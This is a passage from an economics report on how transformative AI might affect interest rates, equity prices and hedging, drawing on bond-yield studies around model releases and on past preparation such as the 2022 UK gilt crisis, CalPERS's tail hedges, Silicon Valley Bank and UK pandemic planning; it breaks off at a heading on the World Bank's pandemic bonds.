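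*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), an earlier paper by the same economist, finds that interest rates would rise sharply. In its model, AI workers replace human ones, and each household's share of the AI workers depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households race to build up wealth beforehand. They accept a low ordinary return on capital because it also brings a claim on future AI labour. Lending brings no such claim, so households lend only at high interest rates. One-year rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the race.

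Maresca regards the two papers as the ends of the range of theoretical possibilities. They differ mainly in whether ordinary households can buy a stake in AI. If households can, they compete for it and rates rise. Otherwise, they crowd into safe bonds and rates fall.

### Richer savers and safer governments

Rates could also fall because the rich save more. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, describe a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero in which the gains from AI go mainly to households that save a larger share of their income as they get wealthier. For example, if workers spend 90% of their income and owners of capital spend 40%, moving $100 billion from wages to profits adds $50 billion to saving. With more money available to lend, interest rates fall, which supports high share prices and more investment in AI.

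Rates can fall without anyone becoming poorer, so falling rates would not prove that workers were losing out. Investment is the main force pushing rates up. Firms that expect AI to be profitable want to borrow for data centres and robots, and rates fall only if saving grows faster than this demand for loans.

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron, offers an explanation that applies only to government bonds. Their yields include some compensation for the risk that the government will struggle to pay. Faster growth makes the debt safer because it raises tax revenue much more than spending. By the Congressional Budget Office's rule of thumb, if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion but mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Lustig and colleagues apply the same reasoning to faster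 growth and estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion.

Their estimate of the effect on yields is shaky, because they give a fall of about 0.7 points in one place and 1.01 in another. The argument also assumes that Congress will not return the extra revenue through tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003. A larger problem with applying the rule of thumb to the concentrated boom is that it comes from an economy in which wages supply much of the tax revenue. If income moved from wages to lightly taxed profits, growth might improve the government's finances much less.

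Wachter and Wachter, who used companies' investment to estimate AI's productivity gains, find only a small rise in safe rates. In their model, everyone shares in the boom, so higher growth pushes rates up, but uncertainty about when further booms will arrive pushes them down. The table gives the results for the extreme case where AI has become the whole economy, with a 4% yearly chance of a boom.

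| Risk aversion | Safe rate without AI | Safe rate with AI | Equity premium without AI | Equity premium with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90% | 5.85% | 0.12% | 1.84% |
| 3 | 3.63% | 4.16% | 0.39% | 3.53% |
| 6 | 3.10% | 3.18% | 0.92% | 4.51% |

In Wachter and Wachter's headline results, which assume a risk aversion of 3, the safe rate rises by about half a percentage point and the equity premium by about 3 points. In their scenarios for 2030, where AI supplies between 8% and 39% of output, the safe rate rises by 0.2 to 0.55 points and the premium by at most 0.6. They add that safer public finances could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of the rise in US government yields, and that yields might even fall.

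The equity premium rises in this model because shares pay best when everyone is rich and needs the money least. A worker whose wages had collapsed would need that money most. The model leaves out such workers, so it fits the shared boom much better than the concentrated one. It also puts the equity premium without AI at 0.39%, compared with Maresca's 6%, which is a reason not to rely heavily on its exact figures.

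### What bond yields did when new models came out

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi examine US government bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors took transformative AI seriously and believed the standard prediction, yields should have risen on good news about AI.

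Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the decline lasted for about six weeks after a model's release. Most of it began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside experts often get early access. METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi tested whether the falls could be due to chance. One test compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Another kept the release dates but shifted the yield record by up to 199 trading days in either direction. They also separated good news from bad, counting a release as good news if Metaculus forecasters moved their expected date for general AI closer around that time, which happened for 17 of the 30 releases. The table shows how often each test would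 produce results at least this extreme if releases had no effect, after correcting for testing many bonds at once.

| Releases | Test | Three weeks either side | Six weeks either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 4% | 13% |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 8% | 15% |
| 17 with good news | Random dates | 0.7% | 4% |
| 17 with good news | Shifted yields | 3% | 12% |
| 13 with bad news | Random dates | 98% | 74% |
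| 13 with bad news | Shifted yields | 100% | 100% |

The evidence is fairly strong for good news over the shorter window and weaker elsewhere. The shifted-yields test is also less sensitive because it has to leave out releases after early July 2025. Dropping any single date made little difference, which matters because GPT-4 and the first Claude came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. When certain sets of two or three dates were dropped, the falls remained but were no longer statistically significant.

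Oddly, yields did not rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the news was not really bad. Around those 13 releases, forecasters still raised their estimates of the chance of human-level AI by 2040 by an average of half a percentage point, compared with 1.3 points around the good-news releases.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, object that windows of several weeks include too much unrelated news. They looked at only three days around each AI release and still found declines in the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Around releases up to September 2025, four estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. Since their lows in 2020 or 2021, the same estimates rose by about 1.2 percentage points on average, and news about government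 deficits explained only a fifth of that rise. AI news may therefore have lowered rates while something else raised them by much more.

### Why several explanations fit

The standard formula, with *γ* set to 2, implies that the average release lowered investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or about 1.5 points over 30 releases. It is hard to believe that three years of AI progress led investors to expect growth to be that much slower.

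Alternatively, each release could have lowered the probability investors gave to extinction, or to a world so rich that money no longer matters. That yearly probability would have had to fall by about 2.9 percentage points in total, so it must have started at least that high. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds moved apart at long maturities, and extinction would make both equally worthless.

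Maresca's explanation, based on anxious workers, and Caballero's, based on wealthy savers, both fit the falls in interest rates better than the fiscal explanation does. The bond data don't favor either of these two. If AI had made US government debt safer, the price of insurance against a US default should have dropped around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that price.

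PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields to a lower term premium, the extra yield investors want for tying up their money. It explains the falls in yields by precautionary saving and better public finances. PIMCO manages bond funds, so it stands to gain if investors believe AI is good for bonds. If the paper is right about the term premium, only about half of the fall reflects lower expected short-term rates.

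The best clue about distribution comes from *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025). Yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their developers control, but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and modify. Corporate and inflation-protected bonds followed a similar pattern. This suggests that investors weren't reacting only to how fast AI was improving, because then both kinds of release should have moved yields in the same direction.

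The contrast between closed and open releases may depend on which releases one counts. Andrews and Farboodi got results similar to their original ones when they added releases from Meta and DeepSeek, whose flagship models were open. Björkegren also concludes that the combined effect of all AI releases on yields may be smaller than one would infer from the closed ones alone. A natural reading of the contrast is that closed models concentrate the gains in a few firms, while open ones spread them. That would fit Maresca's and Caballero's models, in which rates fall because the gains go to a minority.

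All of these studies measure small changes in ordinary times. A fall of a tenth of a percentage point after a new chatbot's release makes it unwise to assume that rates would rise in a boom, but it does not establish that they would fall by two points.

### Planning without knowing the direction

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner advise governments to favour policies that hold up across different AI scenarios, and the same advice applies to anyone exposed to interest rates. The simplest way to follow it is to own assets whose value rises and falls with the value of what one owes. An institution that owes a fixed real sum in thirty years can buy a bond that pays that sum on that date. It then doesn't need to predict rates, provided the bond's issuer pays and nobody can demand the money from the institution early.

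Buying the same bond as a bet is much harder to justify. If the real rate will go from 2% to either 0% or 7%, the bond makes money on average only if the chance of a fall is above 48%. An investor can't determine from the models or the market evidence whether it is.

Stress tests should therefore cover both rising and falling rates, as well as a much higher equity premium, which both Maresca (2026) and Wachter and Wachter predict even though they disagree about safe rates. A higher premium could make it very expensive to raise money by selling new shares, so an institution that might need more capital in a boom has some reason to raise it beforehand.

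Interest rates alone would also be a poor trigger for action, because a rise might only reflect worries about government debt and a fall might only reflect an ordinary recession. Falling rates combined with a shrinking labour share and fast growth would be much harder to mistake for a recession.

Better data on who is saving could narrow the disagreement. If Maresca is right, households without shares should expect lower incomes and save more as AI improves. If Caballero is right, most of the extra saving should come from the wealthy. If the fiscal explanation is right, yields should fall furthest in heavily indebted countries that stand to collect more tax from AI. Christensen and Rudebusch report that overall saving rates and surveys of expected inflation do not yet support any of the explanations, but opposite changes among rich and poor households can cancel out in national totals.

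Researchers could also repeat the bond tests on the models released in 2026, which are far more capable than most of those in the original sample. They would need to choose the list of releases and the length of the windows before looking at the yields. If yields again fell after closed releases and rose after open ones, that would greatly strengthen the case that rates depend on who gets the gains.

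## Whether financial markets can insure those who would lose

A pension fund can guard against a fall in interest rates by buying bonds that match what it owes, but it cannot buy similar protection against a fall in its members' wages. Insurers can cover ordinary job losses because premiums from the many customers who keep their jobs pay for the few who don't. If AI cut most people's wages at once, premiums from the remaining customers would not cover the claims.

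Shares in AI firms are the obvious substitute for insurance. If AI moves income from workers to the owners of AI firms, a worker who owns their shares loses wages but gains on the shares. The shares should then pay off when wages, and perhaps other firms' shares, do badly.

### AI shares as insurance

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models what people would pay for this protection. AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper from a page-and-a-half outline by Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board.

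In the model, households earn wages and trade listed shares, while AI owners hold private stakes in AI firms. Total consumption normally grows by 2% a year. Each year there is a chance *p* of a "singularity", a sudden jump in which total consumption rises by half but households' share of it halves. Household consumption therefore falls by a quarter, to 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times its old level.

AI shares pay 15% of all dividends before the jump and 32% after it. Total dividends also rise by half, so AI dividends grow to 3.2 times their earlier size, while other firms' dividends grow to only 1.2 times theirs. Households bid up the price of AI shares because the larger dividends arrive when households need the money most. Chen sets *γ*, the measure of how fast extra money loses its value, at 4, which makes a dollar worth about three times as much to a household after the jump as before it.

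The table shows the resulting share prices as multiples of yearly dividends.

| Yearly chance of a jump | Chance that a jump causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Extinction risk narrows the price gap between AI shares and other shares because insurance is worthless if nobody survives to collect it. The gap is also small unless a jump is fairly likely. A 1% chance each year adds up to 26% over thirty years, much higher than the surveyed economists' growth forecasts suggest. At 0.1% a year, or 3% over thirty years, AI shares cost only slightly more.

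These prices follow from the model's equations, so the main doubts concern its assumptions. Chen chose the size of the jump and of the fall in households' share as illustrations. Chen also notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, which fits the model, but acknowledges that faster profit growth explains part of this and that the S&P 500 also includes many AI firms.

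### What households cannot buy

AI shares are only a partial hedge in the model because founders' and early investors' stakes are not for sale. Some of the firms that will profit may not exist yet, a problem that Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas emphasised in a 2012 paper on which Chen builds. Economists call markets incomplete when people cannot insure against some risks because the assets they would need are not traded. If households could buy the missing stakes, they would share fully in the jump, and most of the gap between the two share prices would disappear.

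More stock market listings would help, but founders would probably keep large stakes, and nobody can buy shares in a company that does not exist yet.

A single pension fund can still buy extra AI shares from other investors, but households as a group can buy more only if AI owners sell, so their extra demand mostly raises the price. The 25% fall in household consumption already accounts for the returns on the listed shares households hold.

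Chen's result also depends on who sets share prices. Chen's households expect AI to make them poorer, so they accept a lower return on AI shares, whereas the shareholders in Maresca's and in Wachter and Wachter's models demand a higher one. Real shareholders may resemble Chen's households less. *US households hold record wealth, but AI poses a $27 trillion risk* (Randall, 2026) cites figures from the insurer Allianz's research arm that the richest 10% of US households own 87.3% of the shares and mutual funds held by households. AI shares may therefore be cheaper insurance than Chen's model implies, but most of the people who need that insurance own very few shares. Public ownership of AI shares is one possible remedy.

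### Why uninsured households might block AI

In an extension of the model, a jump has a 70% chance of going well for households and a 30% chance of going badly. Households start with 70% of total consumption. If the jump goes well, they end up with all of it and consume 2.1 times as much as before. If it goes badly, their consumption falls by a quarter. They can prevent the jump by permanently giving up 1% of their consumption.

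The economy grows by half in either case, so the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but nothing forces them to. Chen finds that households with a *γ* of 10 would block AI, even though the good outcome is more than twice as likely as the bad one. If these households could buy the AI stakes they cannot buy now, their consumption would rise by half in either case, and they would let AI go ahead.

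This result depends on households being extremely risk-averse. With *γ* at 10, the gamble is as bad for them as a guaranteed 14% cut in consumption. With *γ* at 4, the value used for the share prices in the table, the gamble is as good as a guaranteed rise of about 9%, and households would have no reason to block it.

The proposition is also incorrect as stated. In a preface written without AI, Chen acknowledges this and says it holds only without extinction risk. The model gives extinction a score of zero and every living household a negative score, so extinction counts as the best outcome. Chen adds that the agents that tested the paper should have caught the mistake. The error does not undermine the general point that some opposition to AI may come from people who would accept the risk if they could insure against it.

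### Sharing the gains afterwards

Taxes and transfers could partly replace the missing insurance. Chen considers a much larger jump, in which total consumption rises tenfold but households' share falls to a twentieth of its old level. Without transfers, households consume half as much as before. If the government taxes AI owners' consumption at 30% and gives the money to households, households consume 3.5 times as much as before, even after 27% of the money is lost to waste and fraud.

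The same tax and waste would also leave household consumption slightly above its old level after the smaller jump. By Chen's formula, consumption would rise from 0.75 to about 1.05 times that level.

In the concentrated boom, transfers would be affordable too. Five years of 30% annual growth would raise output from 100 to 371. Wages would fall from 60 to 45, leaving 326 in other income. The government could replace the lost wages by taking about 5% of that income, or 9% if half the money were wasted.

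Collecting the money could be much harder. Chen's calculation assumes that the government can tax the owners, who may live abroad, and that the tax does not shrink the boom. The paper suggests designing such transfers in advance and triggering them if a singularity occurs, much like the dormant payment system.

### Whether the hedge would pay

An institution that buys AI shares today may be paying full price for the insurance. If a jump has a 1% chance each year and there is no extinction risk, the model's equations imply that AI shares return about 5.9% in a year without a jump, while other shares return 9.7%. The difference of 3.8 percentage points is in effect the insurance premium. After ten years without a jump, an investor in AI shares would have 30% less than an investor in other shares.

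If the jump came, the price of AI shares would rise to about 2.4 times its old level, and the price of other shares to 1.2 times. At pre-jump prices, AI shares are the better investment on average only for someone who puts the chance of a jump above about 3% a year. A pension fund that puts the chance lower could still buy them for protection, but it should expect a lower average return.

It could also buy the wrong firms. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, note that many listed internet firms of the late 1990s proved hugely overvalued even though the internet later transformed the economy. They find similar risks in parts of the AI industry, including highly valued private developers and application firms with thin profits. An investor could be right about AI and still lose money because the profits went to a firm that was private, foreign or not yet founded. Buying a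 broad range of AI firms, including chipmakers and data-centre owners, would reduce this risk but would not provide stakes in the private firms.

Taxes on AI owners would also fall on pension funds that own AI shares, unless the law exempted them. In Chen's model, a tax that pays for transfers lowers the price of AI shares even before any jump, because households need the hedge less. A fund that had bought at the higher price would lose money when the government announced the policy, though the transfers would give its members a different kind of protection. A government facing mass unemployment might go further and seize the AI firms.

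Another risk with contracts that promise a payment in a boom is that the seller may be unable to pay. A call option, for example, gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and a bank that has sold many of them could owe more than it has if AI shares rise tenfold. People who own the shares directly don't rely on the bank, but they still need courts that enforce property rights.

Even a hedge that pays in full may do so when people have less need of the money. AI shares would probably rise in the shared boom as well as the concentrated one. With *γ* at 4, an extra dollar is worth only a sixteenth as much to someone whose consumption has doubled, so a large part of what a fund spends on AI shares could go towards payouts to people who would be rich anyway.

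### If AI disappoints

AI shares would do the most harm if no boom came. In *What happens if the AI bubble bursts?*, the consulting firm Oliver Wyman estimates that a crash like that of the early 2000s would wipe out about $33 trillion, more than the yearly output of the United States. In the earlier crash, the NASDAQ fell by nearly 80%, while the S&P 500 fell by half and took seven years to recover. Oliver Wyman also describes a milder path, in which AI shares fall without a wider market crash.

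Workers could also lose their jobs in such a crash. In a scenario by S&P Global (2025), the S&P 500 loses more than half its value and more than 2.5 million US jobs disappear. Someone who had bought AI shares to protect against losing their job to AI could then lose both their job and their savings.

Even a 25% fall in the S&P 500 would cost US households about $27 trillion, or 14% of their net worth, according to an Allianz estimate reported by Randall. Oliver Wyman's dollar figure for a fall twice as deep is only slightly higher, so the percentages are probably safer for planning than the dollar amounts.

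Many institutions already own a lot of this risk. Oliver Wyman calculates that seven large technology firms make up 35% of the S&P 500. A $10 billion pension fund with 40% of its money in an S&P 500 index fund has $1.4 billion in those seven firms, even if its trustees have never discussed AI. The fund would lose $700 million if the seven firms lost half their value, and would gain nearly $2 billion if they rose as much as AI shares do in Chen's jump.

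With those two outcomes, the position breaks even on average if a boom is a bit over a third as likely as a crash, and gains money if a boom is more likely than that. If members value a dollar three times as much in the boom, the position is worthwhile when a boom is more than about an eighth as likely as a crash. But this calculation assumes a dollar has its ordinary value in the crash, so it overstates the hedge's benefit if members also lose their jobs then.

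A crash could also come before a boom. The internet's largest economic effects came after the dot-com crash, and a fund that had to sell its shares at the bottom would have missed the recovery. In an IMF blog post, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) warn that pension funds and insurers hold more assets that are hard to sell and rely more on the same asset managers, so many could end up selling at the same time.

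The size of the hedge should therefore depend on how much the fund can lose without having to sell. If the trustees could bear a loss of 5% of the fund's assets and wanted to survive an 80% fall in AI shares, they could hold at most 6.25% of the fund in those shares. The fund in the example already has 14% in the seven firms. If the trustees counted all of these as AI shares, they would have to sell more than half of them and would lose more than half of the protection against a concentrated boom.

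Call options would ease this conflict, because the most the buyer can lose is their price. If the fund spent $10 million a year on options and estimated a 1% chance of the boom each year, the options would have to pay $1 billion in the boom for the fund to break even on average. They would expire worthless in most years, and trustees can lose patience with that, as the California public pension fund CalPERS did when it dropped its crash protection shortly before the 2020 crash.

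### Mission hedging

A charity or public agency may have a different reason to own AI shares, because its work would become more urgent in a boom. Roth Tran (2015), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, calls this approach mission hedging. For example, a foundation that fights lung cancer might buy tobacco shares so that it has more money to spend in years when more people smoke.

Suppose the number of smokers will be either one million or two million, with equal odds, and every $100 million spent on a campaign persuades 10% of them to quit. A foundation with a steady $100 million would help 150,000 people on average. If it held tobacco shares that were worth $150 million when smoking was high and $50 million when it was low, it would help either 300,000 people or 50,000, an average of 175,000. It would have the same amount of money on average but help 17% more people.

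Roth Tran's model shows when this works. If a foundation moves a little money from asset *k* to asset *j*, its expected benefit changes in proportion to

E[*U*′] E[*rⱼ* − *rₖ*] + (*βⱼ* − *βₖ*) Cov(*U*′, *rₘ* − *r*₀) + Cov(*U*′, *εⱼ* − *εₖ*),

where *U*′ is the value of an extra dollar to the foundation, *r* is an asset's return, E means the average and Cov measures how closely two things move together. The first part is the difference in average returns. The middle part covers the risk of the whole market, where *β* is an asset's sensitivity to the market and *rₘ* − *r*₀ is the market's return above the safe rate. The last part covers *ε*, the ups and downs that belong to one firm alone.

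Ordinary investors get rid of *ε* by owning many firms, because its ups and downs cancel out across firms and bearing it earns no extra return. A foundation that mission hedges keeps some of it if the firm does well when the foundation's money can do the most good. This makes its portfolio less diversified and may also lower its returns. Institutional Investor's *Why Endowments and Foundations Should Invest in Bad Companies* gives Roth Tran's example of coal, where returns may be too low to justify the hedge, and mentions the risk of a public backlash.

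Mission hedging suits institutions with a narrow purpose. The American Economic Association (2019), in an article on the published version of Roth Tran's paper, notes that universities have broad goals and generally lack a mission closely tied to climate change, so they have less reason to hedge against it with oil shares. It also finds little evidence that one foundation's trades affect a company's finances, which weakens the objection that mission hedging helps the firms whose shares the foundation buys.

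In *A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'*, Hillebrandt (2018) requires that the firm cause the harm, whereas Roth Tran's formula requires only that the firm do well when the harm occurs. A reply in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the paper names AI safety as one of the most promising uses, with AI companies as the hedge. It adds that investors lose flexibility, because they may have little money if another cause turns out to matter more. A group that campaigns for limits on AI and holds this hedge would also make money if its campaign failed, which could weaken its resolve or its credibility.

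A pension fund is poorly suited to insuring workers against lost wages by holding AI shares. Its legal duty is to pay pensions, and it usually owes members nothing extra if they lose their wages, so it can justify the shares mainly as protection against the fall in contributions that lower wages would cause. An unemployment insurance fund or a charity that retrains workers is much better suited, because a concentrated boom would bring it many new claimants.

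But such a charity also has to prepare for ordinary recessions. Roth Tran suggests that a foundation training unemployed people might prefer shares with a low *β*, since it needs more money when markets are falling. AI shares would give it more money if AI took jobs during a boom, but less if a crash in AI shares caused job losses. To protect against both, a charity could keep enough cash and safe bonds to get through a crash, and buy AI shares only with money it would not need until a boom.

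## What past preparation for rare events achieved

Institutions have used most of these methods to prepare for other rare events. British pension funds and the Californian fund CalPERS bought hedges, the US Federal Reserve and the British government planned with scenarios, and the World Bank set a trigger that would release money in a pandemic. Insurers in Florida mostly relied on past experience until Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several of them.

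### British pension funds and the 2022 bond crisis

Many British pension funds had hedged against falling interest rates with long-term UK government bonds, or gilts. They also wanted to keep money in shares, so they borrowed to buy more gilts. Managers call this liability-driven investment (LDI), and by 2022 the funds had more than £1 trillion in it.

Jon Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, explained to Parliament how the hedge could go wrong. In a simplified version of his example, an LDI fund holds £100 of gilts and owes £50 to a bank, which leaves a cushion of £50. A 50% fall in the value of the gilts would wipe out the cushion. A 30% fall would shrink it to £20, and to restore its original ratio of debt to assets, the fund would have to either sell £30 of gilts or get £15 in cash from the pension funds that own it.

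On 23 September 2022, the government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, and investors sold gilts. The yield on thirty-year gilts rose by 1.6 percentage points in a few days. The largest one-day rise since 2000 had been 0.29 points, and regulators and fund managers had generally tested for a sudden rise of no more than 1 point. A 1-point rise cuts the value of a gilt that pays a single sum in thirty years by about 25%, which would halve the cushion in the example. A 1.6-point rise cuts it by about 37%, which would remove three quarters of the cushion.

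LDI funds that could not raise cash quickly enough had to sell gilts, which pushed prices down further and forced more sales. *Lifting the lid on a liquidity crisis* (2023), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, estimates that these investors sold about £6 billion of gilts, net of purchases, before the Bank stepped in. Managers had warned the Bank that they might soon have to sell at least £50 billion more, in a market that normally traded £12 billion a day. By the evening of 27 September, several LDI funds expected to start winding up the next morning.

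The Bank announced on 28 September that it would buy up to £5 billion of long-term gilts a day, and thirty-year yields fell by more than a percentage point that day. The offer itself did much to calm the market. Stapleton's *Bank of England announces additional measures to support LDI and gilt market* reports that after eight auctions the Bank had bought only about £5 billion of the £40 billion it had offered to buy. It later began buying inflation-linked gilts too, and had bought about £19 billion of gilts in total when the purchases ended on 14 October. The Bank of England's *Financial stability buy/sell tools* reports that it had sold all of these gilts by January 2023.

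Higher yields may have made many of the pension funds better off, because their obligations fell by more than their assets did. But the funds were short of cash to meet collateral calls, which a fund that had bought its gilts without borrowing would not have faced.

This is good evidence for holding ready cash alongside a hedge. It also supports robust decision making, which would have tested rises above 1 point to find the one that broke the strategy. If the real rate started at 2%, an LDI fund like the one in the example would lose its whole cushion after a sudden rise of about 2.4 points, less than half the rise in the shared boom. The Bank could also do less to help in that boom. In 2022 it bought gilts for about two weeks and sold them within months, but such brief purchases could not hold down yields that had risen because the economy was growing much faster.

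### CalPERS's crash insurance

CalPERS began buying options in August 2017 that would pay out if share prices crashed. In October 2019, it gave notice to Universa, one of the two firms that ran these hedges, and Universa's position was gone by January 2020. Share prices collapsed within weeks. Bloomberg's *Calpers Missed a $1 Billion Payday by Scrapping Market Hedge* (2020) reported that Universa's hedge would have paid more than $1 billion. CalPERS kept the other hedge, run by LongTail Alpha, until 31 March and made several hundred million dollars from it.

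Ben Meng, then the chief investment officer, defended the decision at a meeting in April (CalPERS 2020). He expected such hedges to cost 3% to 5% of the amount protected, when CalPERS expected to earn only 6% to 7% on the shares themselves. The options market was also too small to protect much of such a large fund. Meng preferred long-term government bonds and a less volatile mix of shares. CalPERS had held both since mid-2018, and they reduced its losses in the crash by more than $11 billion.

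The $11 billion is a weak defence of dropping the options, because CalPERS already held the bonds and the other shares while it was paying for the options and could have had both gains. Meng also said that CalPERS would have dropped the options even if it had known the crash was coming. His reason was that betting directly against shares would have been cheaper, but that strategy works only for an investor who knows when the crash will come.

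The argument about cost is stronger. In Institutional Investor's *Nation's Largest Pension Fund Stopped Paying for Crash Insurance in January*, Meng warned against judging a decision by its outcome, so it is fairer to ask whether the hedges were worth their usual price. They cost 0.07% of the fund in the year to June 2019, or about $230 million based on Meng's other figures. If the two hedges would have paid $1.4 billion in March 2020, that would have covered about six years of costs. US shares fell by a third or more three times between 2000 and 2020, about once every seven years, though the hedges would probably have paid less in the slower falls. On this rough estimate, the hedges cost slightly more on average than they would have paid, as insurance usually does.

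Bloomberg reported that several of Meng's subordinates at CalPERS had argued for keeping the hedges. A source in Institutional Investor's *The Inside Story of CalPERS' Untimely Tail Hedge Unwind* said the programme may have been cut in a purge of inefficient outside managers. If so, CalPERS may have judged its insurance partly by the standards it used for investments meant to make money every year.

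A hedge against explosive growth would test a board's patience much more than the Universa hedge, which lasted about two and a half years at most. If a boom had a 1% chance of starting each year, a board that gave up after the same time would have a 97.5% chance of receiving no payout. Before buying such a hedge, a board should probably decide how many years it will pay for it and what evidence would justify stopping early.

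### The Federal Reserve's stress tests and Silicon Valley Bank

Each year, the Federal Reserve tests whether large US banks could survive a severe recession. In its *2022 Stress Test Scenarios*, unemployment reaches 10%, share prices fall by 55% and short-term interest rates stay near zero. The ten-year government bond yield drops to 0.75%. Inflation, about 8% when the test began, falls to about 1% within three quarters.

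Actual short-term rates were close to 5% a year after the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022. Even the stress test's milder baseline scenario had them at only 1.5% by early 2025. By mid-2022, the American Bankers Association's *2022 Stress Test Results and Emerging Headwinds* (2022) noted that interest rates were already far above the stress-test values.

CU Times' *Fed's Bank Tests Overlooked Risk of Rapid Rise in Interest Rates* (2023) reports that the Federal Reserve had already asked banks to plan for rapidly rising rates in its 2013 and 2015 tests. The 2022 test also included rising government bond yields, but only in a separate shock for banks with large trading businesses.

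Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which mostly served technology companies, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to ask for another $100 billion the day after. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March. Officials initially estimated that the failures of SVB and another bank would cost the deposit insurance fund $20 billion (Fortune, 2023).

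The missing scenario does not explain SVB's failure, because SVB never took the 2022 test. Congress and the Federal Reserve had loosened the rules for banks of its size in 2018 and 2019, so its first test was not due until 2024. The Federal Reserve calculated that SVB would have taken its first test in 2020 under the old rules. But the 2022 test might have made the bank look safer than it was, because the test assumed falling long-term rates, which would have raised the value of the bank's bonds.

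SVB's managers also had warnings. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure, published in April 2023, found that the bank had breached its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, managers dealt with a breach by changing their assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits. They also removed hedges that would have protected the bank against rising rates.

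Supervisors were also slow to act. In June 2022, Federal Reserve staff listed Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) among the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to capital. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its problems, but SVB failed before they delivered it. Kupiec (2023) told the US Senate that anyone could see from the bank's ordinary regulatory reports, without a stress test, that it was probably insolvent by early March 2023.

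Adding a scenario with rising rates would still have taken little effort, and the Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) case supports testing for rate changes in both directions. Feldberg (2024) told Congress that the core of the test had changed little in a decade, although the Federal Reserve added exploratory scenarios in 2024. A test that always starts from a recession cannot show how a bank would do in the shared boom, when growth and interest rates are both high. But the SVB case also shows that someone must have the power to act on a bad result, and that managers must not be able to change the assumptions to avoid one.

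### British planning for the wrong pandemic

Before 2020, British officials considered a pandemic the country's most serious civil emergency risk and had planned for one in detail. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that they had planned for the wrong pandemic.

The British government's 2019 risk assessment used two scenarios for infectious diseases. In one, pandemic influenza killed 820,000 people in Britain, and in the other, a new disease other than influenza killed 200. Covid-19 later killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. Officials had based the smaller scenario on the 2003 outbreak of SARS, another coronavirus, which caused only one confirmed infection in the UK. They had no scenario in which a coronavirus spread as widely as influenza.

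The national strategy, which dated from 2011, also assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading. Planners aimed to cope with between 210,000 and 315,000 extra deaths in fifteen weeks and gave little thought to preventing them. Britain therefore had no testing and contact-tracing system that it could expand to cover millions of people.

Exercises had exposed some of these problems. In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of the seventh week of an influenza pandemic. They concluded that Britain's plans and resources could not cope with a severe pandemic. The government set up a board to fix this, but the board did not meet for a year from November 2018, and the ministerial committee above it last met in February 2017.

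Exercise Alice, held in February 2016, came closer to Covid-19 because it simulated an outbreak of MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus. It produced twelve actions, including a plan to expand testing, a study of South Korea's experience with MERS and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. Nobody assigned the actions to anyone. The study of South Korea was never finished. In January 2020, South Korea used laboratories it had built up after MERS to find and isolate Covid-19 cases quickly.

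Hallett rejects the claim, made by some witnesses to the inquiry, that Covid-19 was too unlikely for anyone to have foreseen. She points out that SARS and MERS had already shown that coronaviruses could cause serious outbreaks. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit, gave a more practical defence, saying that her staff lacked the capacity to plan for several kinds of pandemic.

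Hallett replies that the cost of being unprepared vastly outweighs the cost of preparing. This is clearly true of the pandemic that happened, but a finance ministry also has to consider the many disasters that don't. Hallett recommends giving less weight to likelihood when setting priorities, which makes it harder to decide which unlikely disasters to spend money on first. The government's scientific advisers had a better answer to Hammond's problem, which was to build general capabilities, such as laboratories and contact tracing, that would help against many diseases.

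Cygnus did lead to one useful real option, a draft emergency law for an influenza pandemic. The government used the draft as the starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020. Adapting it was much easier than writing a new law during the emergency.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

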